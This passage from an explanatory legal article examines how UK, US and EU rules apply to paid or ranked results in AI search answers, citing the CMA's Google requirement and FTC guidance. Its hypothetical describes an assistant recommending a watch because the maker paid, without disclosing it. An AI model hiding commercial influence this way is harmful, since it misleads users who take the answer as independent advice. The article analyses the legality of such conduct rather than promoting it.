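The UK has a rule that expressly covers AI answers, but it applies only to Google. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator impose special requirements. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

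On 17 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its generative AI search features. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to be transparent about how it ranks those results. Publishers that Google has manually excluded from its search index must have a way to settle disputes, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*.

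These protections are mainly for businesses that depend on Google. A shop could complain that an Overview unfairly left out its watches. The runner might benefit from a fairer selection, but the requirement doesn't give her a right to see more than one watch. Objective criteria can also serve her badly. Ranking watches by number of reviews, for example, would apply the same rule to every brand but favour the best known.

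The requirement also exempts Google's experiments with new search features for six months. Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* reports the Professional Publishers Association's objection that Google could make changes that seriously affect publishers before the rule fully applies. Some freedom to experiment is useful, because Google can't easily learn whether a new layout treats sites fairly without trying it. But AI search has changed so quickly that a feature could reach many people and change again within six months.

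### Paid results in the US

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 2002, its staff advised search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones. The staff wrote to them again in 2013 because the labels had become harder to notice, and recommended both visible text labels and visual cues such as shading. They added that a voice service should disclose paid results aloud, clearly enough for ordinary listeners to hear and understand.

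That advice fits AI assistants well. If an assistant speaks a single paid recommendation, a label on a screen the runner isn't looking at won't help her. In 2023 an FTC staff post applied the same principle to generative AI and advised companies to clearly separate paid content from unpaid content. Staff advice isn't binding, so to penalise a company, the FTC would normally have to show that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

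The FTC alleged that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, claimed payment didn't affect its rankings while it was selling higher positions to lenders. LendEDU settled in 2020 and agreed to pay $350,000. An AI company that promises independent answers, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT, would take a similar legal risk if it sold places in those answers.

### A true recommendation that someone paid for

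Suppose the runner asks an assistant for the best marathon watch. It searches the web and replies, "I'd choose watch A. It lasts 30 hours with GPS on and weighs 45 grams." Both facts are correct, but the assistant named watch A because its maker had paid for the mention, and the answer doesn't disclose the payment.

In the EU, the company would probably be breaking the ban on undisclosed paid results, which covers both advertisements in search results and payments for a higher ranking. The company could argue that a single watch has no "higher ranking", but a paid recommendation still looks like an advertisement.

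If that argument succeeded, the general rules on misleading consumers would still apply. The proposed Digital Fairness Act largely restates them, and Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a practice can mislead people even if its information is accurate. Companies also may not conceal commercial intent when doing so is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Giving the correct battery life and weight is therefore not a complete defence.

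Under the general rules, the company could dispute whether disclosure would have changed anything. It might cite the e-book experiment, in which labels made no significant difference, though that result may not hold for a $300 watch. This dispute doesn't arise under the blacklist, because an authority doesn't have to show any effect on decisions.

An American case would depend on what a reasonable user takes "I'd choose watch A" to mean. Most people would probably take it as the assistant's own assessment, and the payment affects how far they should trust that assessment. The FTC would have a good argument that the answer was deceptive, especially if the company had promised independence. UK consumer law, which grew out of the same EU directive, also prohibits misleading omissions. The CMA's fair-ranking requirement would apply only if the answer came from Google's search service.

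The result changes with the facts:

| Change to the case | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The assistant clearly discloses the payment beside the recommendation | Generally lawful, if its other claims are true |
| The assistant says no other watch lasts as long, and this is false | Misleading even with the disclosure |
| The assistant buys watch A without asking | The proposed EU act would require disclosure and the runner's confirmation |
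| Nobody paid, and the model chose watch A because it came first in the search results | The rules on paid results don't apply |

Suppose the company clearly labels watch A as a paid result, and watch B costs the same but would suit the runner better. The rules on paid results don't require the assistant to mention watch B. Calling watch A the best when the company knows otherwise could break the law, but the assistant could avoid that by saying only that watch A is light and lasts 30 hours. The runner would know from the label that the maker had paid, but she would have to find watch B herself.
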